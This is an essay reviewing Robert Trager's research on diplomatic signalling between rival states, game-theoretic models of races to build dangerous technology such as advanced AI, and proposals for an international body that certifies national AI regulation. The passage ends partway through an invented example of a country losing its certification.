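# Robert Trager's research on diplomacy, technology races and international AI governance

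## Early career and the study of how rival states communicate

Robert F. Trager is a political scientist who works on international security and, more recently, on the international governance of artificial intelligence. His research includes mathematical models of how hostile governments come to believe each other, models of races to build dangerous technology, and proposals for international bodies to oversee AI. According to *Robert Trager*, his staff profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he co-directs the Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. He is also international governance lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and a senior research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

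Trager studied philosophy at Middlebury College, graduated in 1995, and took a master's degree at the London School of Economics in 1997. Before starting his doctorate he worked in investment banking at Lehman Brothers in New York, according to his faculty biography at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He finished his doctorate at Columbia University in 2007. Some summaries wrongly say it is from Oxford, possibly because he held a fellowship there in formal analysis and international relations in 2005–06. He taught at UCLA from 2006, with a visiting year at Yale, and, according to CERIS, a Brussels centre for international studies, returned to Oxford in 2021. In his second book, *The Suffragist Peace* (2023), he and Joslyn Barnhart argue that women's votes lead to fewer wars.

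### Why a state should doubt its rival

Most of Trager's work before AI concerns crisis bargaining, in which two states could fight over an issue but might both do better to settle. What each can get depends on its resolve, meaning its willingness to fight, or to bear other costs, rather than concede. A state knows its own resolve but can only guess at its rival's. Simply announcing that it will fight gives the rival no reason to believe it, because if such announcements made the rival more likely to give way, a state with no intention of fighting would make them too. The political scientist James Fearon gave this argument its best-known form in 1995, and many scholars concluded from it that private diplomacy hardly matters as a source of information.

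States also have reasons to look more harmless than they are. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016) cites the French diplomat François de Callières, who advised in 1716 that a ruler should make threats only immediately before striking, so that the victim has no time to find allies.

The standard solution is a costly signal, an act such as mobilising troops that conveys information because a state that cared little about the issue would not accept the expense. A costless signal, or cheap talk, is a statement that is free to make. The distinction is subtle, and Trager illustrates it with a sum of money. If sending a message costs the sender $100 whatever happens afterwards, the signal is costly. It is costless if the message is free but the listener responds by taking $100 from the sender, even though the sender loses the same amount.

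A liar can therefore come to regret a statement even when making it carries no direct penalty. Suppose an airline asks a job applicant how many hours he has flown. An applicant who lies to become a steward loses nothing by it, but one who lies to become a pilot may crash the plane, so the airline can give his answer some weight. This works only when the two sides share an interest, in this case avoiding a crash. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, cheap talk conveys nothing. In the 2000s, it was an open question whether states on the brink of war share enough interests for cheap talk to work between them.

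### A threat that can backfire

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) starts from an exchange in the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would go against German interests. On the usual theory, this reply should have been worthless, because Germany gave up nothing by sending it, no domestic public heard it, and the wording was too guarded to put much of Germany's reputation at stake. Russia believed it anyway, and from then on expected Germany to support Austria. One Russian diplomat, Kartsov, attributed the abandonment of the idea of war to the warning from Bismarck, the German chancellor.

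Trager's explanation is that both governments knew Russia might ally with France if it took offence. Germany had defeated France six years before, and Bismarck had described this danger in a circular to his own diplomats. Germany would not have run the risk if it cared little about Austria, so Russia could infer that it did care. Russia did not turn to France at that point. The Franco-Russian alliance came some fifteen years later, after much else had gone wrong between Berlin and St Petersburg. But the argument depends on Germany's fear of a realignment in 1876, and the circular is good evidence of that fear.

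Earlier models could not capture this because they gave the target of a threat only two options, to stand firm or to concede. Real targets do much more. After Kennedy and Khrushchev had threatened each other over Berlin in June 1961, Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American resources around the world, and Kennedy began to take the idea of a nuclear first strike more seriously. Trager builds such reactions into a game between a threatening state and a target. They dispute an outcome somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, where the threatening state wants 1 and the target wants 0. The status quo is *s*. The game has three stages:

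1. The threatening state makes a threat or keeps quiet. Its choice of words changes nobody's options or payoffs.
2. The target decides whether to take the disputed action, which moves the outcome to *s* − *ε*, in its own favour. It also decides whether to prepare for war. Preparing costs *k* whether or not a war follows, cuts the threatening state's chance of victory from *p*(0) to *p*(1), and makes fighting cheaper for the target.
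3. Each side decides whether to attack. One attacker is enough for a war.

"Preparing" means arming, mobilising, or finding new allies. The same logic covers striking first, because a target that has prepared may attack even if its opponent would have backed down. Each side knows its own cost of war but not the other's, and a low cost means high resolve. If the target takes the action without preparing, the threatening state gets *s* − *ε* from peace and *p*(0) minus its cost of war from fighting, so it fights only when that cost is below *p*(0) − *s* + *ε*.

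Trager then looks for equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If preparation has no effect, he gets the old pessimistic result that every state threatens and the target learns nothing, because a weak state can threaten, see what happens and back down without loss. If preparation works, a bluffer can no longer count on backing down safely, because its threat may lead a stubborn target to arm and attack. States with little at stake therefore prefer to say nothing, so a state that does make a threat is more likely to mean it.

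As an invented example, suppose the target initially sees a 0.4 chance that the other state is resolved. Suppose also that resolved states always threaten and unresolved ones do so a quarter of the time. The probability of a real threat is then 0.4, and the probability of a bluff is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If the target hears a threat, it should raise its estimate of the chance of resolve to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73, and if it hears none, it should lower the estimate to zero. If all unresolved states bluffed, a threat would leave the estimate at 0.4.

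In Trager's worked example, the status quo is 0.6, the disputed action shifts it by 0.2, and preparation by the target cuts the threatening state's chance of victory from 50% to 30%. The target initially sees a 14% chance that its opponent would fight over the issue. About 34% of targets would respond to a threat by preparing and going to war, so only 46% of potential threateners make one. A threat therefore raises the target's estimate to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero. Targets back down 66% of the time after a threat and never without one.

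These equilibria require a moderate risk that the target will arm in response to a threat. If the target looks very likely to give in, even the weakest state will make threats, and they will again convey no information. If the target looks too likely to arm, no state wants to warn it. Trager proves that informative threats are possible when preparation is effective, neither side is too sure about the other, and the cost of preparing is at least as large as the stake (*k* ≥ *ε*). The last condition is sufficient but not necessary. It rules out a target that would rather arm and carry on than comply, because the threatening state would gain nothing by revealing its resolve to such a target.

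### When a resolved state keeps quiet

In the same model, war can also start when a strong state pretends to be weak, whereas most signalling theories have weak states pretending to be strong. The strong state may hide its strength because a warning would give a stubborn target time to prepare. Trager illustrates this with Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981. If Israel had first demanded that Iraq stop building the reactor, Iraq would most likely have readied its air defences instead of complying.

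Sometimes a state attacks a target that would have complied with its demands. The attacker thinks the target is probably stubborn, the target thinks the attacker is probably not serious, and neither learns otherwise. Trager calls the result a "diplomatically avoidable war", one that a different message would have prevented. Surprise attacks and honest threats can occur in the same equilibrium. The most resolved states attack without warning, somewhat less resolved ones threaten and mean it, weaker ones bluff, and the weakest stay silent and do nothing.

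Trager also reports that, in his simulations, being able to communicate lowers the probability of war from 14% to as little as 4%. This is hard to reconcile with the article's worked example, in which 46% of states threaten and 34% of targets respond by going to war. Those rates imply war in roughly 16% of cases, slightly more than without communication. Counting only the wars in which the threatening state was itself willing to fight gives about 4%, but that leaves out the wars that a resolved target starts against a bluffer. The discrepancy weakens the claim that informative threats keep the peace, though it does not affect the proof that threats can be informative.

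Trager also acknowledges a limit. Every cheap-talk model has an equilibrium in which nobody listens, so nobody has a reason to speak truthfully. He gives reasons for thinking this equilibrium is the less plausible one, but the mathematics can show only that private words *may* carry information. Archival research is needed to find out whether they do.

### Four ways for words to carry weight

Trager's first book, *Diplomacy* (2017), extends both the theory and the archival research. It sets out four mechanisms that can make private statements believable, alongside the older idea that states tell the truth to protect a reputation for honesty.

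One way a state can convey resolve is through the scope of its demands. In 1859 Piedmont was stirring up revolt in Austria's Italian provinces, and Austria demanded that Piedmont demobilise. Mediators proposed a compromise in which Austria would also pull its troops back from the border. Austria refused, and the British ambassador in Vienna, Lord Loftus, concluded that it would not accept any such deal. Trager (2013) reconstructs the reasoning in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*: Austria had given up a compromise that Piedmont was much more likely to accept than the original demand, and would have done so only if the difference was worth a fight.

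Two conditions must hold. Both sides must share in the gains from avoiding war, so that a compromise is worth having, and a large demand must be less likely to succeed than a small one even when the target believes the threat behind it. A less resolved state must then choose between a lower chance of getting everything it wants and a higher chance of getting part of it. Unlike the bluffer in the 2010 model, it decides for itself whether to fight, so the risk it faces is getting nothing, not being drawn into a war. However, offering a compromise can also reveal that a state would concede more. In Trager's reading, this happened in 1938, when Britain's early concessions led German leaders to expect larger ones.

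The second of the four mechanisms, the one at work in 1876, is risking a breach in relations. The others involve a third state. A promise to defend a protégé is believable because it may embolden the protégé to start a war, a risk the patron would not take if it badly wanted to stay out. When a state privately offers to negotiate or renegotiate an alliance with another power on worse terms for itself, it exposes itself to exploitation, so the other power can infer that the state expects a conflict elsewhere and wants support.

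### What British officials wrote down

In *How Perceptions of Intentions Form*, a chapter of the book, Trager (2017) used the Confidential Print to find out where beliefs about other states come from. The Print consists of documents that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch, and from the 1850s it included nearly every important Foreign Office paper. Most statistical work on threats looks only at whether the other side backed down, but Trager wanted to study the change in beliefs that comes before that.

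His main dataset covers 1855 to July 1914 and draws on three published collections, which together contain the important papers of the period. In *The Inference Dataset* (2017), an appendix to the book, each observation is an inference that the British drew about the security-related behaviour or intentions of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany or Russia, paired with its cause. Two causes for one conclusion therefore count as two observations, as do two conclusions from one cause. When officials drew the same inference again, Trager coded the first instance and counted the repeats. A second dataset contains the security-related demands, offers and assurances that other European powers made between 1900 and the outbreak of war.

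In the 2016 review, Trager gives the main estimate, that about half of the inferences came from diplomatic encounters. Military factors, such as weapons building and calculations of relative power, accounted for far fewer. The data also fit some of the models' finer predictions. One is that a threat from a weaker adversary conveys more information, because the weaker state risks more by making it.

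The estimate of one half needs to be treated with caution, for reasons that Anne Sartori, a political scientist whose own theory rests on reputations for honesty, gives in a review symposium on the book, Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XI-16*. Diplomats write to persuade their superiors and to look good, often in a hurry, and they may not know why they believe what they believe. They also write about what their job puts in front of them, so Foreign Office papers will be full of things that people learned through diplomacy, and the army's files might give a different picture. This is a serious problem for the estimate as a measure of how important diplomacy was, but much less of one for the narrower claim that experienced officials regularly changed their minds because of words alone, which is already more than the pessimists allowed.

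### Objections and a second archive

The other reviewers in Maddux and colleagues admired the book but criticised its assumptions. Marcus Holmes, who studies face-to-face diplomacy, objects that Trager conflates resolve with intention. Austria's refusal of the compromise in 1859 showed that it would not give way, but it might still have kept negotiating or looked for allies instead of fighting. Holmes adds that the size of a demand depends partly on who is judging it. Egypt's president Anwar Sadat suffered heavily for his visit to Israel in 1977, and Israeli defence officials still suspected a trick. Even a perfectly clear signal concerns only the coming weeks or months, so it may be a poor guide to a state's later resolve in a dispute that lasts for years, such as one over a nuclear programme.

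Brian Rathbun, a long-standing critic of rational-choice models, argues that a rational state would ignore an outrageous demand and make a counter-offer instead of ending the bargaining. He thinks people walk out because they are offended, and that Trager's theory works because spite is so common. Trager replies that a state can have reason to stop bargaining without being outraged. If a rival threatens war unless a state gives up its nuclear weapons programme, surrendering some tanks instead would weaken the state without preventing the war, so it does better to look for a protector or even to strike first.

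He grants that the models depend on the players holding particular expectations, and that more than one set of expectations can sustain itself. If everyone sees concessions as signs of weakness, they will be signs of weakness, but if people are ready to see them as a search for mutual benefit, they sometimes will be that instead. The models cannot show which expectations the players hold.

Todd Hall, of Oxford, objects that the findings may not carry over to states that do not share the same diplomatic rules, as the Bolsheviks at first did not. The diplomats in Trager's data had spent generations refining rules that all of them understood. The archive also cannot reveal the signals that officials overlooked because of prejudice. Trager accepts that stated reasons may be rationalisations and that what went unsaid may matter as much, and leaves both to future work. Hall's objection about shared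 rules matters most for anyone who wants to apply the theory outside pre-1914 Europe, because even if the theory's logic is sound, its starting conditions may not hold there.

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) provides a large test from a different century and a different government. It applies statistical learning methods to more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, including White House assessments of Soviet resolve. Private statements moved those assessments more than public ones did, and public statements were noisier. This supports Trager's view over theories that treat public threats as more credible because leaders face domestic penalties for backing down. But material actions had a greater influence than either kind of statement. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since Trager counted how often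 officials cited a source, while Katagiri and Min estimated how far each kind of signal shifted an assessment. A government could learn from conversations often and still change its assessments most in response to material actions.

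## Models of races between states to build dangerous technology

From about 2021, Trager and several co-authors studied races in which two rival states compete to be the first to build a powerful technology, such as advanced AI or a new biological weapon. The states know how hostile they are to each other but may not know how capable the other is, and the technology may go wrong and harm them both. In the earlier crisis-bargaining models, each side is unsure how much the other cares about the dispute, and the danger is war.

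Older models of arms races mostly deal with states that accumulate weapons they already know how to make. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) explain why a race for a new technology is different. In a race to accumulate existing weapons, both sides can stop at some point, because a navy with a hundred ships gains little from one more, and a state that can already destroy its rival has no material need for more destructive power. A state that has almost built its first nuclear weapon, by contrast, has gained hardly anything, because the advantage comes only with the final breakthrough.

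Developing a technology can also be dangerous in itself. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues found the flaw in his calculations but stayed uneasy until the first test in 1945. They went ahead partly because the United States had feared that Germany would get the bomb first. They faced what Trager and his co-authors call the safety-performance tradeoff, in which a state can either make the technology safer or improve its own chance of winning the race.

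### A race with a single decision

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the tradeoff between safety and performance as a game that two states play once. Each state starts with a research capability *x*, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the technology works without disaster if that state wins. Its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*, so each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit.

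A state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its performance minus its rival's and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20. Decisiveness is low in early research, when luck matters a great deal, and high when everyone knows what remains to be done.

Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both sides. If one side wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, the loser gets 0.1, only slightly more than in a disaster.

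The logic is easiest to see when decisiveness is extremely high and both capabilities are public. The better performer then wins for certain. The laggard will cut its own safety to overtake the leader, but only down to a point, because winning with a technology that will probably fail is worse than letting the leader win. That point is (1 − *η*) times the leader's safety. To stay in front, the leader must match the performance the laggard could reach there, and this fixes the leader's safety at the smaller of 1 and gap/*η*, where the gap is the difference in capability. Since the leader wins, its safety alone determines the risk. For an enmity of 0.9:

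| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | none |

Closely matched rivals are therefore the most dangerous. A leader that is far enough ahead can afford to be completely safe.

### Does it help to know the rival's capability?

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows its own but not its rival's, or both capabilities are public. Making capabilities public can make the race safer or more dangerous, since the states may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and abandon safety.

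Their main figure uses an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. In it, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. As decisiveness falls, luck matters more, so two states that know they are well matched gain less by cutting corners and quickly become more careful. Under private knowledge, much of the risk comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, and these states change their behaviour more slowly.

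With the figure's values, the extra danger of openness disappears again when decisiveness is extreme, where the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of about 49.5% under both private and public knowledge. It persists at that extreme only if capabilities vary more widely. When the states do not know their own strength, the risk at the same extreme is 20%, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it. But a government that runs a large research programme will usually have some idea of how good that programme is, and the paper treats complete ignorance only as a lower bound on what states know.

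The paper offers historical cases as evidence. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily, working in secret and taking more risks. The model predicts this change when decisiveness rises. However, the United States had also entered the war by then, which raised enmity, so the case does not show which of the two factors caused the change.

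In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built more in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. In the paper, this is an example of how a state behaves when it wrongly thinks it is behind. It illustrates a costly misjudgement well, but the evidence concerns the number of missiles built, not safety given up. The space race, the paper's example of two close rivals with public capabilities, posed little danger to the world.

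In one extension of the model, the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, and both become less careful. This extension matters for AI because a company or state that comes second may still run dangerous tests.

### What changes when states can wait

In this first model, a state cannot delay its decision until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper marked preliminary, presents a model in which it can. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in every period. It can wait, or it can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. Full deployment, meaning the most powerful version it can build, carries the highest risk of disaster. Partial deployment, one level lower, is safer but less likely to win. At level 3 a state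 has mastered the technology and faces no risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* is enmity, between 0 and 1.

The most surprising result concerns risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. In the paper's low-enmity example (*e* = 0.3), the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If full deployment has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back at first, and they deploy only the partial version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits but the leader deploys partially, and both deploy fully if the laggard catches up. Below 17%, both deploy fully from the start.

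Under the model's rules, when full deployment has a 22% chance of disaster, the race as a whole has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster. Reducing the first figure to 16% raises the second to about 17%. Further safety improvements lower the total risk, but even at 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the total is slightly above 5%, so the states were better off when the technology was too dangerous to use.

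These figures assume that the two states settle on the safest equilibrium, which they may not do. They also come from a model with only three levels of knowledge, so behaviour changes in jumps. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a related model that Modeling Cooperation built with Trager, makes a more cautious claim. Competition can cancel out much or all of the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but an increase in total risk requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

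In both models, safety research helps most when competitors are already reckless. Such competitors are using the most powerful version of the technology they can build, so they can't respond to better safety by taking more risks. Safety research is therefore more reliably useful between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, who have been showing restraint and could abandon it as the technology becomes safer.

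### Why a close race can be safer

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that catches up may become less dangerous, whereas in the race with a single decision, the danger is greatest when rivals are close. In the single-decision race, catching up only makes the contest tighter, so a small sacrifice of safety is more likely to decide the winner. When states can learn, catching up also means understanding the technology better. A laggard at level 1 has to accept the full risk to deploy anything, but at level 2 it can deploy something just as capable at only partial risk.

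A tie is safer than a gap only if the laggard would gamble when behind. For that, it must badly want to avoid losing, and its inferior technology must have a reasonable chance of working. Stafford and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the other parameters, whether a tie or a gap is more dangerous depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the basic version of the technology has any decisive effect, good or bad. If the product is high, the laggard gambles and a gap is more dangerous. If it is in the middle range, the laggard waits and a tie is more dangerous. If it is low enough, everyone waits until the technology is safe.

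So a third country cannot tell from the size of the gap alone whether to help the laggard or the leader. The paper discusses both options but recommends neither as a general policy. It presents measures that reduce enmity as a better option, because higher enmity never lowers the risk in the model, while almost every other parameter can raise or lower it.

### Paying a laggard in knowledge

*The IAEA Solution*, also marked preliminary, examines whether two rivals could agree not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, two states gather ordinary AI knowledge, which is immediately useful, and some unknown future discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI". The state that makes this discovery first benefits in every later period, and the other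 is harmed. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, the leader gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets useful technology without doing the research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

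In the paper's worked example, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it has little to fear from a race. With other parameter values, the pact can hold over a wider range of gaps. If ordinary AI knowledge is not very profitable, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any pact. Agreement can be easier when losing is worse. If the penalty for losing in the example falls from 4 to 1 per period, the pact fails at every gap because the leader no longer minds racing.

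Paying the laggard not to race may fail because the laggard stands still while the leader moves on. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing beforehand, so the deal may unravel from the beginning. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat. In some cases, however, payments work and sharing does not.

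The pact can hold despite some secrecy. A laggard may have no reason to do hidden research if transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule instead. But the gap between them then widens or narrows with luck. After a long run of failures, the leader may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

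Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Countries close to being able to build a bomb insisted on that promise during the negotiations, which fits the idea that a credible laggard can extract a deal. But some studies they cite find that civilian assistance makes a weapons programme more likely, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes such a programme less likely.

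I think the comparison underplays an important difference. The five recognised nuclear powers already had their weapons in 1968, and other states knew what living alongside them was like. The laggard in the model, by contrast, has to help its rival be first to build a technology that does not yet exist, and the pact does not limit what the winner may do with it.

### How far the assumptions can be trusted

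All three papers model a race between two states, each acting as a single decision-maker. But AI companies make many of the relevant decisions, and there are more than two of them. Stafford and colleagues report that their main results hold with three or more players, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) suggest in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that the number of competitors matters a good deal. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

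Two of the models also assume that a disaster is at least as bad as losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* states this explicitly, and in the single-decision model losing can be as bad as a disaster but no worse. Neither model covers a government that expects a victorious rival to destroy it but thinks a disaster might spare it. Such a government would presumably take even more risks. The pact model has no such restriction, and in its worked example losing is far worse than an accident.

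The single-decision model also assumes that each unit of added safety reduces performance by one unit. In practice, a more reliable system may also be more useful, and a richer developer may be able to afford both safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the second possibility with a model in which competitors buy safety and performance separately and the price of computing power affects how they divide their spending. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it makes the outcome more or less dangerous depends on the number of firms.

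Nobody has measured decisiveness or enmity for AI, and it is not obvious how anyone would. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how certain people sound about future progress, which is a rough guide at best, since companies have reasons to sound certain. Yet their advice on openness reverses at a particular level of decisiveness. More recent models also rely on unmeasured values. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar contest and concludes that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, but it assumes a value of 0.85 for the safety of a racing state. I would trust the directions of these effects more than the thresholds, and would not base a policy on a threshold.

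The case for openness also changes when a race unfolds over time. In a single-decision game, information about a rival can affect only what a state believes, because the state has no later move in which to respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of safety research. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm can hold back as long as the other does. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible.

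Hiding new capabilities for a while makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Openness lets each side make its restraint depend on the other's, a benefit that the single-decision model leaves out. Emery-Xu and colleagues had named this as a question for later work. This benefit does not refute their result, but it weakens any general argument for secrecy in close races.

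### Testing the models on people

Historical cases are few and can be read in more than one way, so experiments are useful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, participants chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more. After the fifth round, the race had a one in five chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

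Each Unsafe choice raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out all the player's earnings. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

Before the study, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and unsafe play was common throughout.

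The paper's reported results come from exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern is that participants responded to their opponents' choices. For a participant who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, being further behind went with more Unsafe play, but this was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

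There is also a simpler explanation for reckless laggards in this experiment. The setback could hit only a player who won or tied, so someone who expected to lose could play Unsafe, collect the extra payment each round and risk nothing. In the models by Trager and his colleagues, a disaster also harms the laggard, which might restrain it. The researchers acknowledge that they tested private rather than shared risk, and that their regressions do not establish causation. The results fit the idea that a laggard cuts corners, but the single-decision model and *Safety Not Guaranteed* both allow for that, so the experiment cannot help to choose between them.

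Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models in place of people, and added races with three to five players. The models behaved very differently from one another, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs, and changing the labels for the two actions could change their choices. An experiment in which a disaster would also harm the trailing player would be a much better test of Trager's models than either of these experiments.

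## Proposals for international AI institutions

The race models explain why rivals cut corners on safety. From 2022 Trager also wrote about institutions that might prevent this, starting with the record of arms control. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022), a solo article in the journal *Orbis*, discusses four dangers: lethal autonomous weapons, AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, technologies that could upset nuclear deterrence, and gene editing. He begins with the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where after eight years governments could barely agree in December 2021 to hold ten more days of discussion.

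Trager concludes from earlier treaties that a ban can be worth having even if a state breaks it. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, but almost no government now admits to having such weapons, and scientists cannot openly work on them. However, he also writes that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". Powerful states accepted the bans on biological and chemical weapons partly because they had other weapons they thought more effective.

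Trager expects leading states to want autonomous weapons, so he proposes a club like the one for nuclear weapons. A few states would keep the technology and police its spread, and states that went without it would receive security guarantees. He acknowledges that software is harder to contain than uranium, but he thinks that building swarms of weapons would still take the resources of a large organisation. He is much less specific about misaligned AI, and says that the best international solutions are hard to determine. More generally, he recommends permanent international bodies that watch new technologies and propose rules early.

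### Certifying countries instead of companies

A year later there was a detailed plan for AI. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge how well each country regulates its own AI industry. The report has twelve authors, two of them from Microsoft, so not every detail is necessarily Trager's own view. It concentrates on frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. The scheme has five steps:

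1. States agree on minimum standards for developing and using AI.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own firms.
3. The IAIO audits the state, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies it if it passes. It does not certify firms or AI projects.
4. Members can ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified places.
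5. Members can also refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to those places.

The proposal leaves the standards open but gives an example with three kinds of licence. A developer would need one licence as a company and another to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, with 10²⁴ operations as the suggested threshold. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would also need a licence. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. The thresholds would have to change as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware.

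Three existing bodies serve as models. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits countries' aviation regulators, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. The International Maritime Organization similarly audits states, and ports can turn away or detain ships from states that fail. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering, also tests whether a country's rules have an effect in practice and publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

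Trager and colleagues cite these bodies' results as evidence that the approach is feasible. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures show that states will change their laws to satisfy an outside auditor. They are weaker evidence that the audits work, because aircraft also became safer for other reasons and, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, the effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

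A stronger version of the scheme would certify only states that had written the trade bans into their own law. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort, and each state would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic, and a government that didn't want to punish a violator would have to change its own law and risk losing its certificate. This version would be harder to launch and could unravel if one large market left. The full report treats the rule as optional. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes the import ban one of the standards and the export ban a possible second one.

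Trager and his co-authors leave military AI out of their proposal for three reasons. Private firms were doing most of the leading work, with US companies investing about $47 billion in 2022 against about $3 billion from the US government. Governments were already discussing civilian rules, and arms control is slow and often fails. They also hope that civilian regulation will produce methods that can be used later in arms control. But their definition of civilian AI excludes anything built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could remove a project from the scheme by taking it over. Governments would have the strongest reason to do this in the kind of race that Trager's models describe.

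### From audit to lost certification

Valdria, an invented country, has one large AI developer and one large data centre. It passes a licensing law that follows the international standards and asks for an audit. The auditors find that Valdria's regulator has the right powers but too few technical staff. The IAIO therefore agrees to monitor the developer on Valdria's behalf, while Valdria remains responsible for imposing penalties. The report proposes this service for countries that cannot afford their own inspectors. Once certified, Valdria can sell AI to member states and buy their chips.

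Three years later, a new government wants the developer to catch up with foreign rivals. It ends the IAIO's monitoring and lets the developer train a very large model without a licence. The law has not changed, but at the next audit the IAIO finds that nobody is enforcing it.

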